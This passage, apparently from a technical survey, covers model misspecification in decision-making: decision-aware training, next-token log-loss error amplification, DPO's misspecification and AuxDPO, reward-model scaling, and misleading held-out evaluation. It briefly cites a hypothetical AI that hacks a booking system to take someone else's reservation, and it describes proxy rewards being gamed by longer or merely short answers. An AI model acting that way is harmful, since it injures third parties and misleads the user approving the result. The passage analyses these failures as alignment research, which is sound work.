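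The perverse explanation differs from the ordinary one by only two minus signs, so it can't be dismissed as needlessly complicated. Skalse and Abate report that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved more generally in 2018 that some degenerate solutions always remain when an algorithm learns the reward and the behavioural model together from one set of data and favours the simplest combination.

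The assumption that people mostly pursue what they value must therefore come from something other than behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans mention the proposal to rely on choices that people make after reflection, perhaps with expert advice or a trial period. This would probably help with Alice, but it depends on an assumption about which choices express a person's values, and we cannot test that assumption by collecting more choices.

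Language models may supply some of this background knowledge. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, recalls once worrying that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it lacked the knowledge that people cared about it. Dragan no longer expects models to lack such knowledge. The remaining worry is that developers still train on a reward model fitted to human feedback, because they have no reliable way to turn a model's knowledge of people's wishes into its training target.

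### What the other three positions assume

The arguments for accurate prediction, decision-aware training and limited optimisation all assume that someone can measure the true objective. Often someone can. For example, a newspaper seller's accounts show the cost of unsold copies, and an electricity operator can put a price on producing too little. Skalse and Abate point out that inferring a person's preferences wrongly may be harmless if the only purpose is to imitate that person.

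If the objective is a person's own preference, an accurate forecast of their behaviour may not contain the quantity needed to make the decision. Decision-aware training has the same problem, because it requires the true loss from each action. If Alice's calendar program computed those losses from the inferred R, training on them would only make it sacrifice her paper more reliably.

Asking people to judge the results does not fully solve this. In one of Dragan's examples, a user asks for a table at a full restaurant, and an AI system hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation with the user's. The user sees a confirmed reservation and approves. That approval is also behaviour, and like the walk to the closed café, it depends on what the person knew. *The Pointers Problem* traces several apparently different failures to a deeper source: people's values concern latent variables,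 which they cannot observe directly. For example, a parent wants a child to be happy but can observe only signs of happiness.

Limiting optimisation depends least on measuring the objective, because a developer only has to judge that familiar behaviour is acceptable and keep the system close to it. Choosing the best limit is harder, because a developer working with real people has no equivalent of the gold reward model that Gao and colleagues used.

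## How wrong a model must be before decision-aware training pays

A shop can measure what each order costs, so it doesn't have to infer people's goals. It still has to choose whether to train its demand model to predict accurately or to minimise the cost of its orders. The earlier arguments support training for accuracy when the model class is right and training on cost when it is badly wrong, but most real models lie in between.

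### One model family, fitted twice

Suppose demand is spread evenly between 0 and 2, in thousands of units, and the shop fits an exponential distribution to it. Each unit of unmet demand costs 9 and each unsold unit costs 1, so the best order is the 90th percentile of demand, which is 1.8. For an exponential distribution with mean m, the 90th percentile is m × log 10, or about 2.30m.

Maximum likelihood matches the average of the data, which gives m = 1 and an order of 2.30, more than demand can ever be. The expected cost is 1.30. Decision-aware training chooses the m whose order would have cost least. With plenty of data, this gives m = 0.78, an order of 1.8 and the lowest possible expected cost, 0.90. That is 31 per cent less than with maximum likelihood, although the model's forecast of average demand is 22 per cent too low.

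Now suppose the costs change and the shop keeps using the same two fitted models.

| Cost of unmet demand (unsold units cost 1) | Lowest possible cost | Model fitted by likelihood | Model fitted to decisions at a cost of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.900 | 1.303 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.763 | 0.923 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.547 | 0.605 |

The exponential curve has too long a tail, and lowering its mean corrects for that at the 90th percentile. When both costs are 1, the best order is the median, where the exponential curve is already too low, so lowering the mean makes the order worse. Decision-aware training for the new costs would have raised m to 1.44, so the shop can avoid this loss by retraining if it has kept its demand records.

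If unmet demand costs about 3.92, however, the exponential model fitted by likelihood gives exactly the right order quantity, even though demand is still uniform.

### The ranking reverses when the class is wrong

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* compares estimate-then-optimise and decision-aware training with a third method, sample average approximation. This method picks the order quantity that would have cost least on past data, without modelling demand.

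If the class contains the truth, the regret of all three methods shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of records. The theorem therefore compares n × regret, which settles into a fixed distribution for each method. For every level x,

P(estimate-then-optimise exceeds x) ≤ P(decision-aware exceeds x) ≤ P(sample average exceeds x)

The first inequality is the advantage of estimate-then-optimise described earlier. The second holds because decision-aware training considers only decisions that some model in the class would recommend. When the class is right, this restriction removes bad candidates and keeps the best one. If every possible decision near the best one corresponds to exactly one parameter value, the restriction removes nothing, and the last two methods perform equally well. This happens when a shop sells one product and fits one parameter.

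In one of the paper's tests, a shop sells two products, with average demands of 3 and 6 and a standard deviation of 1. Unmet demand costs 5 per unit and unsold stock costs 1. The model is given the standard deviation and the fact that the second average is twice the first, which leaves one parameter to estimate. For these settings, the large-sample formulas give the following values.

| Method | Average of n × regret | Chance that n × regret exceeds 1 |
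|---|---|---|
| Estimate-then-optimise | 0.75 | 25% |
| Decision-aware training | 1.67 | 44% |
| Sample average approximation | 3.34 | 74% |

In the paper's 500 simulations of this problem, the ranking was the same, even in small samples. With five products and still one parameter, the first two averages would not change, but the third would rise to 8.34 because sample average approximation has to learn five separate order quantities.

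If the model class does not contain the true model, the ranking reverses. With unlimited data, the regret of sample average approximation still falls to zero. The other two methods may have some regret left, but decision-aware training never has more than estimate-then-optimise.

To test this, the paper set the standard deviations in its model of five products to 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, when all were really 1. The ranking reversed at sample sizes from 10 to 50. It also reversed when the shop had limited capacity, when demand depended on two features, and when an investor chose a portfolio.

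Decision-aware training helps little in the five-product test without a capacity limit, because the model's single parameter can't correct five orders at once. With unlimited data, its regret is about 6.8, compared with about 7.6 for estimate-then-optimise. Both are large given that the best orders cost 7.5. Sample average approximation has a regret of only about 0.17 with 50 records, so a shop with such a poor model would do best to drop it and use sample average approximation instead.

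An analyst cannot always drop the model. When decisions depend on features such as the weather, every past case may have different features. Sample average approximation can then choose the ideal order for each past case in hindsight but give no guidance for a new one. The analyst has to restrict how decisions may vary with the features, and a model is one way to do that. For such problems, the theorem compares only estimate-then-optimise and decision-aware training.

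The theorems are also limited to large samples. For problems without features, they assume no more parameters than decisions, which excludes a one-product shop that estimates both the mean and the spread. In a small sample, according to the paper, a correct model with many parameters may be so noisy that a simpler, wrong model does better.

### Replacing the switch with a gradual change

Taken literally, the 2023 result implies that the slightest misspecification reverses the ranking. In 2025 Elmachtoub and colleagues called this a conceptual gap, since every practical model is at least slightly wrong. They measure how much the misspecification matters by

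δ = limiting cost of estimate-then-optimise − limiting cost of decision-aware training

In the uniform-demand example, δ is 1.30 − 0.90 = 0.40 when unmet demand costs 9, about 0.05 when it costs 1, and zero when it costs 3.92. So δ depends on the decision as well as the model class.

They then split each method's regret into three parts:

regret = limiting regret + part that shrinks like 1/√n + part that shrinks like 1/n

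Decision-aware training is at least as good on the first two parts, whatever the model class. Elmachtoub and colleagues call this its "universal double benefit". The first benefit is the lower limit. The second comes from the slope of the expected cost. For an order w, this slope is

(o + b) × P(demand < w) − b

where o is the cost of an unsold unit and b the cost of unmet demand. At the order of 1.8, the slope is 10 × 0.9 − 9 = 0, so small estimation errors hardly matter. At 2.30, it is 10 × 1 − 9 = 1, so every error in the order changes the cost by the same amount. If noise shifts the fitted mean by 0.01, the cost of the likelihood model's order changes by 0.023, while the decision-aware order's cost rises by only about 0.001.

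This second benefit is mainly reliability. The noise lowers the regret of estimate-then-optimise about as often as it raises it, so the middle part averages zero. With 100 records in the example, estimate-then-optimise has an average regret of 0.40, give or take 0.13, while decision-aware training has an average regret of about 0.01.

Neither method always has the smaller 1/n part of the regret. Estimate-then-optimise keeps the lead it has under a correct model as long as the model class is nearly right. Elmachtoub and colleagues measure nearness by a second number, B₀, which limits how far certain averages and variances under the true distribution differ from those under the fitted model. Both δ and B₀ affect which method does better. When unmet demand costs 3.92, δ is zero, but a uniform distribution is far from an exponential one, and decision-aware training has the lower average regret,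 about 0.80/n against 1.04/n. If demand were exponential, the average regret would be 1.96/n for decision-aware training and 1.27/n for estimate-then-optimise.

The full comparison looks at how likely each method's regret is to exceed a given level. Each entry is approximate, with an error that shrinks as the amount of data grows.

| Misspecification | Levels between the two limiting regrets | Higher levels |
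|---|---|---|
| δ large | Estimate-then-optimise almost always exceeds them, decision-aware training almost never | Decision-aware training is no more likely to exceed them |
| δ small but positive, with estimate-then-optimise ahead on the 1/n part | The same | Estimate-then-optimise is no more likely to exceed very high levels |
| δ zero, class right or nearly right | There are none | Estimate-then-optimise is no more likely to exceed them, and often less |

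In the middle row, decision-aware training has the lower typical regret when data are plentiful, but estimate-then-optimise may be better protected against very large losses. "Very high" means above decision-aware training's limit by more than a certain multiple of δ. The multiple is about 1.8 with the five-product shop's settings and a nearly correct model. Between these levels, the theorems give no general ranking.

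A firm can't use the table to work out how many records it needs before switching methods. The error terms contain unknown constants, and one of them scales as q^(9/4)/√n, where q is the number of parameters and n is the number of records. Even if its constant were 1, a model with ten parameters would need more than 31,000 records before that term fell below 1, and a bound of 1 is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than that. The main paper also reports no simulations, so its regimes are better evidence of which factors matter than of where the boundaries between regimes lie.

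### When model error is about the size of the noise

Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, study the intermediate cases by assuming that the truth moves closer to the model class as the sample grows. This assumption is a mathematical device, since collecting more data does not make a real model class more correct. It keeps the model's error and the sampling noise in proportion, so both remain in the large-sample formulas.

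For a single order quantity, the trade-off takes a simple form:

average regret ≈ (curvature of the cost / 2) × (bias² + variance)

Here bias is how far the order is off on average, and variance is how much it varies from one sample to another. The earlier shop has normally distributed demand with a standard deviation of 20, and 100 days of records. If it uses the correct standard deviation, the variance of the order is 4 for estimate-then-optimise and 11.7 for decision-aware training. If the shop instead assumes a standard deviation of s, estimate-then-optimise adds 1.28 × s to the average, so its bias is 1.28 × (s − 20). Decision-aware training has almost no bias because it can shift the fitted mean to compensate.

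Estimate-then-optimise is therefore better as long as the square of its bias is below 7.7, which holds when s is between about 17.8 and 22.2. With 10,000 days of records, this range narrows to 19.8–20.2. The tolerable error in s shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as sampling noise.

Lan and colleagues distinguish three regimes by how quickly the distance between the truth and the class shrinks.

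| Distance from the class | Bias | Variance | Lowest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild: shrinks faster than 1/√n | Negligible for all | Lowest for estimate-then-optimise, highest for sample average | Estimate-then-optimise |
| Balanced: shrinks like 1/√n | Lowest for sample average, highest for estimate-then-optimise | Lowest for estimate-then-optimise, highest for sample average | Depends on the problem |
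| Severe: shrinks more slowly than 1/√n | Lowest for sample average, highest for estimate-then-optimise | Negligible for all | Sample average |

Decision-aware training comes in the middle on both bias and variance, and the range of errors in which it is the best of the three can be narrow. The 2023 paper varied the five-product test by moving the assumed standard deviations gradually from correct to badly wrong, and the ranking reversed step by step. Applying the bias and variance formula to those settings gives approximate boundaries. The error in the standard deviation is largest for the first product, three-quarters, half and a quarter as large for the next three, and zero for the fifth.

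| Error in the first standard deviation, 50 records | The same, 5,000 records | Method with the lowest average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Below 24% | Below 2.4% | Estimate-then-optimise |
| 24% to 37% | 2.4% to 3.7% | Decision-aware training |
| Above 37% | Above 3.7% | Sample average approximation |

These boundaries apply to one simple problem. Where sample average approximation isn't available, as in most problems with features, decision-aware training would also be the best choice in the range where sample average approximation does best here.

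Some errors in a model do no harm to the decision. Lan and colleagues call a direction of misspecification "impactless" when the bias it causes is negligible compared with the noise. For example, the bias is negligible if the truth departs from the model in a direction that the model could nearly match by adjusting its parameters. Other errors are harmless only for particular decisions. A shop that adds 25.6 units to average demand will order the right amount whenever the 90th percentile is 25.6 units above the average, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like.

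### What a firm can measure

A firm can't compute δ exactly without knowing the truth, but the theorems suggest some checks. The simplest is to estimate the slope of the expected cost at the recommended decision, using records not used in training. For the shop, this means counting how often demand falls below the order. The right order covers demand on 90 per cent of days, but an order of 2.30 would cover it every day. If the true rate were 90 per cent, 50 covered days in a row would happen only about 0.5 per cent of the time. This check needs no second model, and it tests the part of the distribution that matters for the order.

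A firm can also train both kinds of model and compare what their decisions would have cost on the same new records. In the uniform-demand example, a comparison over 100 new days would estimate the difference at 0.40, give or take about 0.07. Small differences take many more records to detect. In the five-product test with 50 training records, δ is about 0.018 at the boundary between the first two methods, and the shop would need roughly 1,450 more records to distinguish it from zero at the usual standard. But a wrong choice near that boundary would cost little, because the two methods have almost the same average regret there.

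The firm can repeat the comparison with different amounts of training data to see whether more data would help. If the cost of estimate-then-optimise levels off while that of sample average approximation keeps falling, the model class is probably the problem. If both are still falling and estimate-then-optimise costs less, the firm has little reason to change.

When these checks are inconclusive, wrongly choosing estimate-then-optimise can lose much more than wrongly choosing decision-aware training. If the five-product model is correct, a shop with 50 records loses only about 0.02 by using decision-aware training instead of estimate-then-optimise, and that loss shrinks as records accumulate. If the model is as wrong as in the paper's test, estimate-then-optimise loses about 0.8 more than decision-aware training, and collecting more records will not remove the difference. This favours decision-aware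 training for a firm with one stable task and complete records of past demand. In the uniform-demand example, decision-aware training would save 0.40 while unmet demand cost 9, but a firm that could not retrain would lose 0.16 if that cost fell to 3.

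## Whether larger models remove the mismatch

Decision-aware training has a lasting advantage only when the model class is wrong, so a firm could instead enlarge the class until it is nearly right. Suppose the driver choosing between two roads has unlimited data and replaces the straight line with a model that splits the range of x into k equal stretches and predicts the average cost in each. With k = 2, the driver switches roads at x = 4, as with the line, and the regret is about 0.19. With k = 4, the driver switches at x = 2 and the regret falls to about 0.06. With k = 8, the model matches the truth and the regret is zero. For any k, mistakes can occur in only one stretch, and the regret is at most about 0.44/k.

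Optimists expect large neural networks to remove the mismatch. A large enough network can approximate almost any pattern, so with enough data its best fit should be close to the truth, and a model close to the truth supports good decisions. The clearest theorem supporting this view concerns language models.

### Long texts when the class contains the truth

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it to minimise the log loss on each next token. The log probability of a whole text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so minimising this loss maximises the likelihood of whole texts.

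One might expect small errors to build up over a long text, as they do when a planner looks many steps ahead. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, cite a 2024 theorem by Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra that rules this out if the class contains the true distribution. It measures error by the squared Hellinger distance between the true distribution p and the model q,

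squared Hellinger distance = Σ (√p − √q)²

where the sum runs over all possible texts. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are equal and 2 when they have no text in common. With n training texts and a class of N models, the trained model satisfies

squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 × log(N/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. For any measure of quality between 0 and 1, the model's texts are on average worse than real ones by at most the square root of this distance.

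With a million models, 100,000 texts and δ = 0.01, the loss of quality is at most about 0.019, whether the texts have ten tokens or ten thousand. With a thousand times as many models, this limit would rise only to about 0.023, so extra capacity adds little to the possible loss when data are plentiful.

Longer texts can still raise the limit on the loss of quality by increasing N, the number of models in the class. A class with two independent options for each position contains 2^H models for texts of H tokens, so the limit is about 0.015 for 10 tokens and 0.12 for 1,000. Real language models avoid most of this growth by using the same parameters at every position.

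The theorem compares the model's texts with those in the training data. A perfect imitation of mediocre advice is still mediocre advice.

### When the best model is slightly wrong

Rohatgi and colleagues show that the guarantee fails when the model class does not contain the true distribution. The best model in the class may have a squared Hellinger distance of at most e² from the true distribution, while next-token training selects one whose squared distance is of order e² × H. Their proof uses a class of two models, illustrated below with made-up numbers.

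Model A is perfect except on a rare kind of prompt, 1 in 10,000, where it gives each correct token a probability of only 1/2. Model B is perfect except on a more common kind, 7 in 100, where it gets the first token wrong 20 per cent of the time. For answers of H tokens, the average log losses are

model A: 0.0001 × H × log 2 ≈ 0.00007 × H

model B: 0.07 × log(1/0.8) ≈ 0.0156

Training therefore selects A for answers of up to 225 tokens and B for longer ones. When answers are 1,000 tokens long, A almost always fails on its rare prompts, which are 0.01 per cent of the total, while B makes a mistake on 1.4 per cent of all prompts. More data would only make training more certain to select B. In the general proof, the share of prompts that B gets wrong grows in proportion to H, and so does the gap between the two models.

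This happens because log loss adds up over tokens. A failed answer is one failure to the reader, but it can add a separate penalty to the loss for each of its H tokens.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give an example in which training spoils common answers without repairing the rare ones. The correct output for most prompts is a series of H fair coin flips. For 1 prompt in H, it is all heads. The model has one parameter, θ, between 0 and 1, and gives heads a probability of

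1/(1 + e^(−θ/√H)) on common prompts, and 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) on rare ones

At θ = 0 the model is exactly right on every common prompt. Raising θ to 1 increases the common prompts' contribution to the average log loss by about 0.125 but reduces the rare prompts' contribution by about 0.38, so training converges to θ = 1.

When H = 10,000, the model now produces an average of 5,025 heads on common prompts instead of 5,000. The difference is half a standard deviation, enough for a statistical test to detect. If a reader accepts only texts with at most 5,012 heads, about 60 per cent of correct texts pass, compared with 40 per cent of the model's. On rare prompts, each token is now heads with a probability of 0.73, but the chance of 10,000 heads in a row is still practically zero.

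A second parameter would solve this problem, because the model could then treat the two kinds of prompt separately. In general, a larger class reduces e², while longer texts increase H. If e² is 0.0001, an error of order e² × H is about 0.01 for 100 tokens. For 10,000 tokens it is about 1, which is too large to guarantee much. Keeping it at 0.01 would require a class whose best model has an e² a hundred times smaller.

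It is uncertain how far this theory applies to real language models. Suppose a model's squared Hellinger distance from the truth is only 0.001 for each token and the tokens are independent. Over 10,000 tokens, the squared distance for the whole text is about 1.99, almost the maximum. Results that assume a small e² are then of little use. Rohatgi and colleagues themselves question whether this way of measuring misspecification is meaningful for training language models on large collections of text. The measure may fit better when developers train a small model to imitate a large one, since they can choose a task on which the small model can closely match the large one.

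### The next-token prediction barrier

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that changing the loss instead of enlarging the model cannot guarantee a factor smaller than order H if the method still fits the model one position at a time. Their bound covers any method that chooses the model for each position using only its earlier choices and the true distribution up to that position, even if it knows that distribution exactly. They call this limit the next-token prediction barrier.

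The proof has two limitations. It concerns model classes with separate parameters for each position, which real language models don't have. Also, the best model in the construction has a squared distance of only 2^(−H) from the truth, which is less than 10^(−30) for 100 tokens, so multiplying it by 100 would make no practical difference. The theorem rules out a better general guarantee, but the examples above are stronger evidence that the problem can be serious.

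A method that scores whole texts can avoid the factor of H. The ρ-estimator, which the statisticians Yannick Baraud and Lucien Birgé developed with colleagues, compares each model q with every rival r in the class. For each training text it calculates

score = (√(r/q) − 1) / (√(r/q) + 1)

where r and q are the probabilities that the two models give to the whole text. The method averages these scores and selects the model whose worst average against any rival is lowest. A score always lies between −1 and 1, so no text can dominate, however long it is.

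For answers of 1,000 tokens, model A's score against B is almost 1 on A's rare prompts and about −0.056 on the prompts that B gets wrong. The average is

0.0001 × 1 − 0.07 × 0.056 ≈ −0.004

so the method selects A, whereas log loss selected B. In general, its squared distance from the truth is at most a constant multiple of e² plus a term that shrinks with more data.

Comparing two models is easy, but a neural network has far too many possible settings to compare in pairs. Rohatgi and colleagues show that even for simple models that learn only the weights on fixed features of the text, no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant factor, or even one that grows like log H. This result assumes that learning parity with noise, a standard cryptographic problem, is as hard as cryptographers believe. Splitting the text into blocks of K tokens reduces the factor to about H/K when there are only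 two possible tokens, but the data and computation needed grow at least exponentially with K.

This left room for an efficient method with a factor between a constant and H. Jiang and colleagues found one for the same simple models with two possible tokens. Its factor is of order √H or d, whichever is smaller, where d is the number of parameters. For 10,000 tokens, √H is 100. When there are many parameters, the method gives less weight to texts that would otherwise shift the fit too far in one direction. Jiang and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method that must return a model from the class can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than √H for every number of parameters.

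These are worst-case results, so ordinary training may do much better on a particular dataset. They also give a strong reason to enlarge the model class, because all the factors multiply e². As the best model in the class approaches the truth, the guaranteed error shrinks even if the training method stays the same.

### A preference model with one parameter too few

Limited capacity can do harm even when the output is a single choice. When developers improve a language model using people's comparisons of pairs of answers, the usual method has two stages, a reward model and then reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons directly. It treats

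β × log(new probability of an answer / original probability)

as the reward of that answer, where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. DPO adjusts the model to make these implied rewards predict people's choices. The usual model of such choices says that a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(reward of a − reward of b))).

The two methods are equivalent if the class contains the best policy for whatever reward people have. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this assumption standard and notes that the derivation of DPO needs it. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows what can happen without it.

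In their example, three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and chooses the answers with probabilities proportional to

(e^θ, e^(−θ), 1)

At θ = 0, each answer has probability 1/3 and the expected reward is 1.00. The implied rewards, apart from a shared constant, are βθ, −βθ and 0. The class cannot represent the true rewards because any θ that puts the second answer above the third also puts the first below the third.

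Suppose almost all the comparisons are between the first and third answers. People prefer the first 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1, so DPO sets βθ close to 1. With β = 2, θ is about 0.5. The best answer's probability falls from 0.33 to 0.19, and the expected reward falls from 1.00 to about 0.88.

This happens with unlimited comparisons, exact optimisation and a starting policy that gives every answer the same probability. The mix of comparisons determines which way θ moves, just as the range of the data determines the slope of a line fitted to a curve. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, θ moves in the right direction. It moves in the wrong direction once comparisons of the first and third answers make up more than about 65 per cent of the data, if the other two pairs are equally common.

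Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction, AuxDPO, that adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each answer in the data. A constraint prevents these numbers from absorbing any part of the reward that should change the policy. In the example, the first two answers must have the same added number. Raising both rewards equally would not change the best θ for small moves from the starting policy, because changing θ raises one answer's probability as fast as it lowers the other's. With the added numbers, the implied rewards can match the true ones exactly, at βθ = −0.5. Developers then discard the added numbers and keep the policy.

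| Method, with β = 2 | θ | Probability of the best answer | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly first against third | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| AuxDPO | −0.25 | 0.42 | 1.09 |
| Accurate reward model, then reinforcement learning | −0.33 | 0.45 | 1.13 |
| DPO with a separate parameter for each answer | none | 0.51 | 1.32 |

AuxDPO approximates the two-stage method more closely as β grows. The last row shows that more capacity would do better than either method, because it removes the restriction.

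Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on language models with 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters. In all 12 comparisons, models trained with AuxDPO scored the preferred answer above the rejected one more often than models trained with DPO. In a separate test, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote its own answers to exam questions in many subjects. It answered 25.4 per cent correctly before training with either method. After training on general preference data, it answered 27.1 per cent correctly with DPO and 39.3 per cent with AuxDPO. When the preference data came from the exam questions themselves, it answered 46.6 per cent correctly with DPO and 52.0 per cent with AuxDPO.

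Another experiment varied which parameters training could change. AuxDPO had a large advantage over DPO when training could change only the last layer or a small add-on to it. This fits the explanation that DPO does worse because the model has too little capacity. But AuxDPO also outperformed DPO when training could change every parameter of the 8-billion-parameter model. Either that model still lacked the capacity to represent people's preferences, or the numbers AuxDPO adds help for some other reason.

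### Larger reward models

The most direct evidence that size helps comes from NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* paper. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters to predict which of two answers people prefer. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of such models, rose with each increase in size, from 92.0 per cent for the smallest to 95.2 per cent for the largest, which is about 40 per cent fewer errors.

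Each reward model was then used to train the same 7-billion-parameter language model. The largest reward model produced the best style-corrected results on ArenaHard, a test of answers to difficult user requests. Training with the smallest raised scores largely by making answers longer. Training with the largest also led to about 3 per cent higher accuracy on a mathematics competition than training with the smallest, but results on programming tests differed by less than 1 per cent.

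Training with the 7-billion-parameter reward model also tended to collapse. Extra measures, including a limit on extreme rewards, extended stable training from 350 to 950 steps. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without these measures.

A larger model's advantage may come partly from lower estimation error rather than from capacity alone. It has usually learned more from its earlier training on text, so it may need fewer comparisons to recognise a good answer.

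Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing models using judge models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which compare two stories and name the better one. A separate judge model with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, then rated the stories. When the judges used in training gave only a verdict, larger ones led to higher-rated stories, and the gains continued even after the judge was larger than the 4-billion-parameter writing model. The benefit of size was less regular for judges that wrote out their reasoning first.

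How the researchers trained a judge also made a large difference. With judges of 4 billion parameters, the writer's rating peaked at 961 when the judge gave only verdicts and at 803 when it reasoned first. These two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so the reasoning may not explain the difference in ratings. All the ratings depend on one learned judge, which agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of new story pairs. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Both studies support using larger reward models, but neither found that the gap between the proxy and the goal disappears.

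### What more capacity cannot repair

Larger models reduce approximation error, but they do not change what the loss measures, which outcomes people recorded, or how many records cover the cases that matter for the decision.

Suppose a restaurant can serve a mild or a spicy sauce. For 60 per cent of diners the spicy sauce is better by 1, and for the other 40 per cent it is worse by 5, so on average it is worse by 1.4. A perfect model of their choices would predict that 60 per cent prefer the spicy sauce, so an optimiser that follows the majority would serve it. A larger model could only predict the same 60 per cent more precisely. The restaurant needs to know the average benefit, which records of diners' choices do not contain.

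Viano and colleagues therefore add ratings of how much better the preferred answer is. Ratings also help when there are few comparisons, because it takes many comparisons to tell large reward differences apart. If one answer's reward exceeds another's by 5, people prefer it 99.3 per cent of the time, and if the difference is 6, they prefer it 99.8 per cent of the time, which is only about four more choices in 1,000. Known guarantees for methods that use comparisons alone get exponentially worse as the range of rewards grows, even when the policy class contains the best policy. Accurate ratings remove this exponential dependence. In tests on three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the best of the new methods had a higher average win rate than DPO, with no increase in model size.

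NVIDIA's experiments show that a model can get worse at a part of the goal that the reward leaves out. After training with the 72-billion-parameter reward model, three language models scored between 12 and 21 points lower on a test of strict instructions, such as word limits. Wang and colleagues blame this partly on the reward model, which favoured qualities people generally like even when these conflicted with the instructions. They reversed the drop with further training that used an automatic checker. In early experiments, training with the checker alone made answers worse in other ways, because a badly written summary could get full marks for being short enough. For two of the models, they solved this by combining the checker's score with the reward model's. They expect that a stronger reward model could also help if its training covered strict instructions.

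Sparse data are a partial exception, because a large model can apply what it learned elsewhere to unfamiliar cases. Wang and colleagues found that larger reward models were more reliable on unfamiliar answers, but still used only prompts from the reward model's own training data because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable.

A larger model cannot help if neither the records nor its earlier training contain the relevant fact. In the treatment example, the outcome rises until t = 0.99 and then drops to zero at t = 1. If an analyst has 50 records spread at random over the range, there is a 61 per cent chance that none lies beyond 0.99. A flexible model could then fit every record exactly, continue the upward line and lead the optimiser to choose t = 1. With 500 records, the chance of missing the drop is below 1 per cent.

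## Whether held-out accuracy shows that a model can be optimised

Analysts usually test a model on held-out data. A flexible model that missed the drop at t = 0.99 could easily pass this test, because held-out records from the same source would rarely include the drop either. The test measures how well a model predicts cases like those in the records. Before optimising against the model, an analyst needs to know how well it predicts the cases the optimiser will choose, and whether acting on its predictions would work better than current practice.

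### How researchers judge their own policies

Bastani and colleagues searched the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 for papers that estimate a model from data, use it to make better decisions and report the improvement. A language model narrowed 875 search results to 111, and the researchers read those and kept 55. In 53 of them, the reported improvement came from a model's predictions, and in 35 of those 53 the same model had also chosen the policy.

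Many of the papers gave no reason for trusting the model's estimate. Of the 53 papers, 25 cited the model's accuracy and 19 its stability when refitted to different samples. Seven cited its calibration, meaning that events given a 70 per cent chance, for example, happen about 70 per cent of the time. Only four used separate data to train a second model for the evaluation, and none used data from a randomised trial. The survey shows how common the practice is in one journal, but not how many of the reported gains were false.

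### A simulation in which placement cannot help

In 2018 Kirk Bansak, Jens Hainmueller and others proposed an algorithm for deciding where refugees should live. Models predict each person's chance of finding work in each location, and an optimiser assigns people to the available places to maximise predicted employment. Two research teams used such models to estimate the gain in employment, and their estimates ranged from 22 to 75 per cent.

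Bastani and colleagues simulated a similar problem in which no placement could raise expected employment. They set

chance of a job = ½ × (effect of the person) + ½ × (effect of the place)

Suppose Anna's effect is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.2, while a city's effect is 0.5 and a town's is 0.1, and each person's chance is the average of their own effect and their place's. If Anna goes to the city and Ben to the town, their chances are 0.55 and 0.15. If they swap, each has a chance of 0.35. The total is 0.70 either way, so as long as every place is filled, changing who goes where cannot raise it.

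The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, assigned at random to 43 locations, and then used the models to optimise the placement of 1,000 new refugees. Gradient-boosted trees, the kind of model used in the 2018 study, overstated the gain in employment, predicting around 60 per cent. Two other kinds of model overstated it less, but had larger errors than the trees in other versions of the simulation.

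Bastani and colleagues also judged the placements with models trained on resampled data. This left much of the false gain for the boosted trees and did not reduce it at all for LASSO, a penalised regression that was the most stable of the three. Checking stability might therefore have raised doubts about the trees but not about LASSO. As Bastani and colleagues point out, the simulation shows that this kind of evaluation can produce an apparent gain where none exists, but it does not show that the real placements were ineffective.

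### Why the usual safeguards fail

The ridge-regression example in the same paper shows how a model can pass every usual check and still promise a false gain. The numbers here are made up. Past assignment was random but sent 99 per cent of people to location B and 1 per cent to location A. The outcome is x plus noise with a variance of 1, where x is a personal characteristic with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Location makes no difference. The analyst fits

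outcome = c₁ × t + c₂ × x + c₃ × t × x

where t is 1 for B and 0 for A. The truth is c₁ = 0, c₂ = 1 and c₃ = 0, so the class is well specified.

At B, only the sum c₂ + c₃ affects how the prediction varies with x, so c₂ = c₃ = ½ fits the records from B as well as the true coefficients do. The ridge penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 1 for the true coefficients but ½ for the even split. With so few records from A, a moderate penalty is enough to bring the fitted coefficients close to the even split.

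The fitted model then correctly predicts x at B but wrongly predicts x/2 at A. For anyone with a negative x, the prediction is higher at A, so the optimiser sends those people there. The predicted average gain over sending everyone to B is 1/(2√(2π)), or about 0.20, but the true gain is zero.

The error adds only 0.0025 to the model's mean squared error on held-out data, compared with a noise variance of 1. Calibration also looks good, because 99 per cent of the held-out records come from B. Random assignment prevents systematic differences between the people at A and at B, but it does not provide more records from A.

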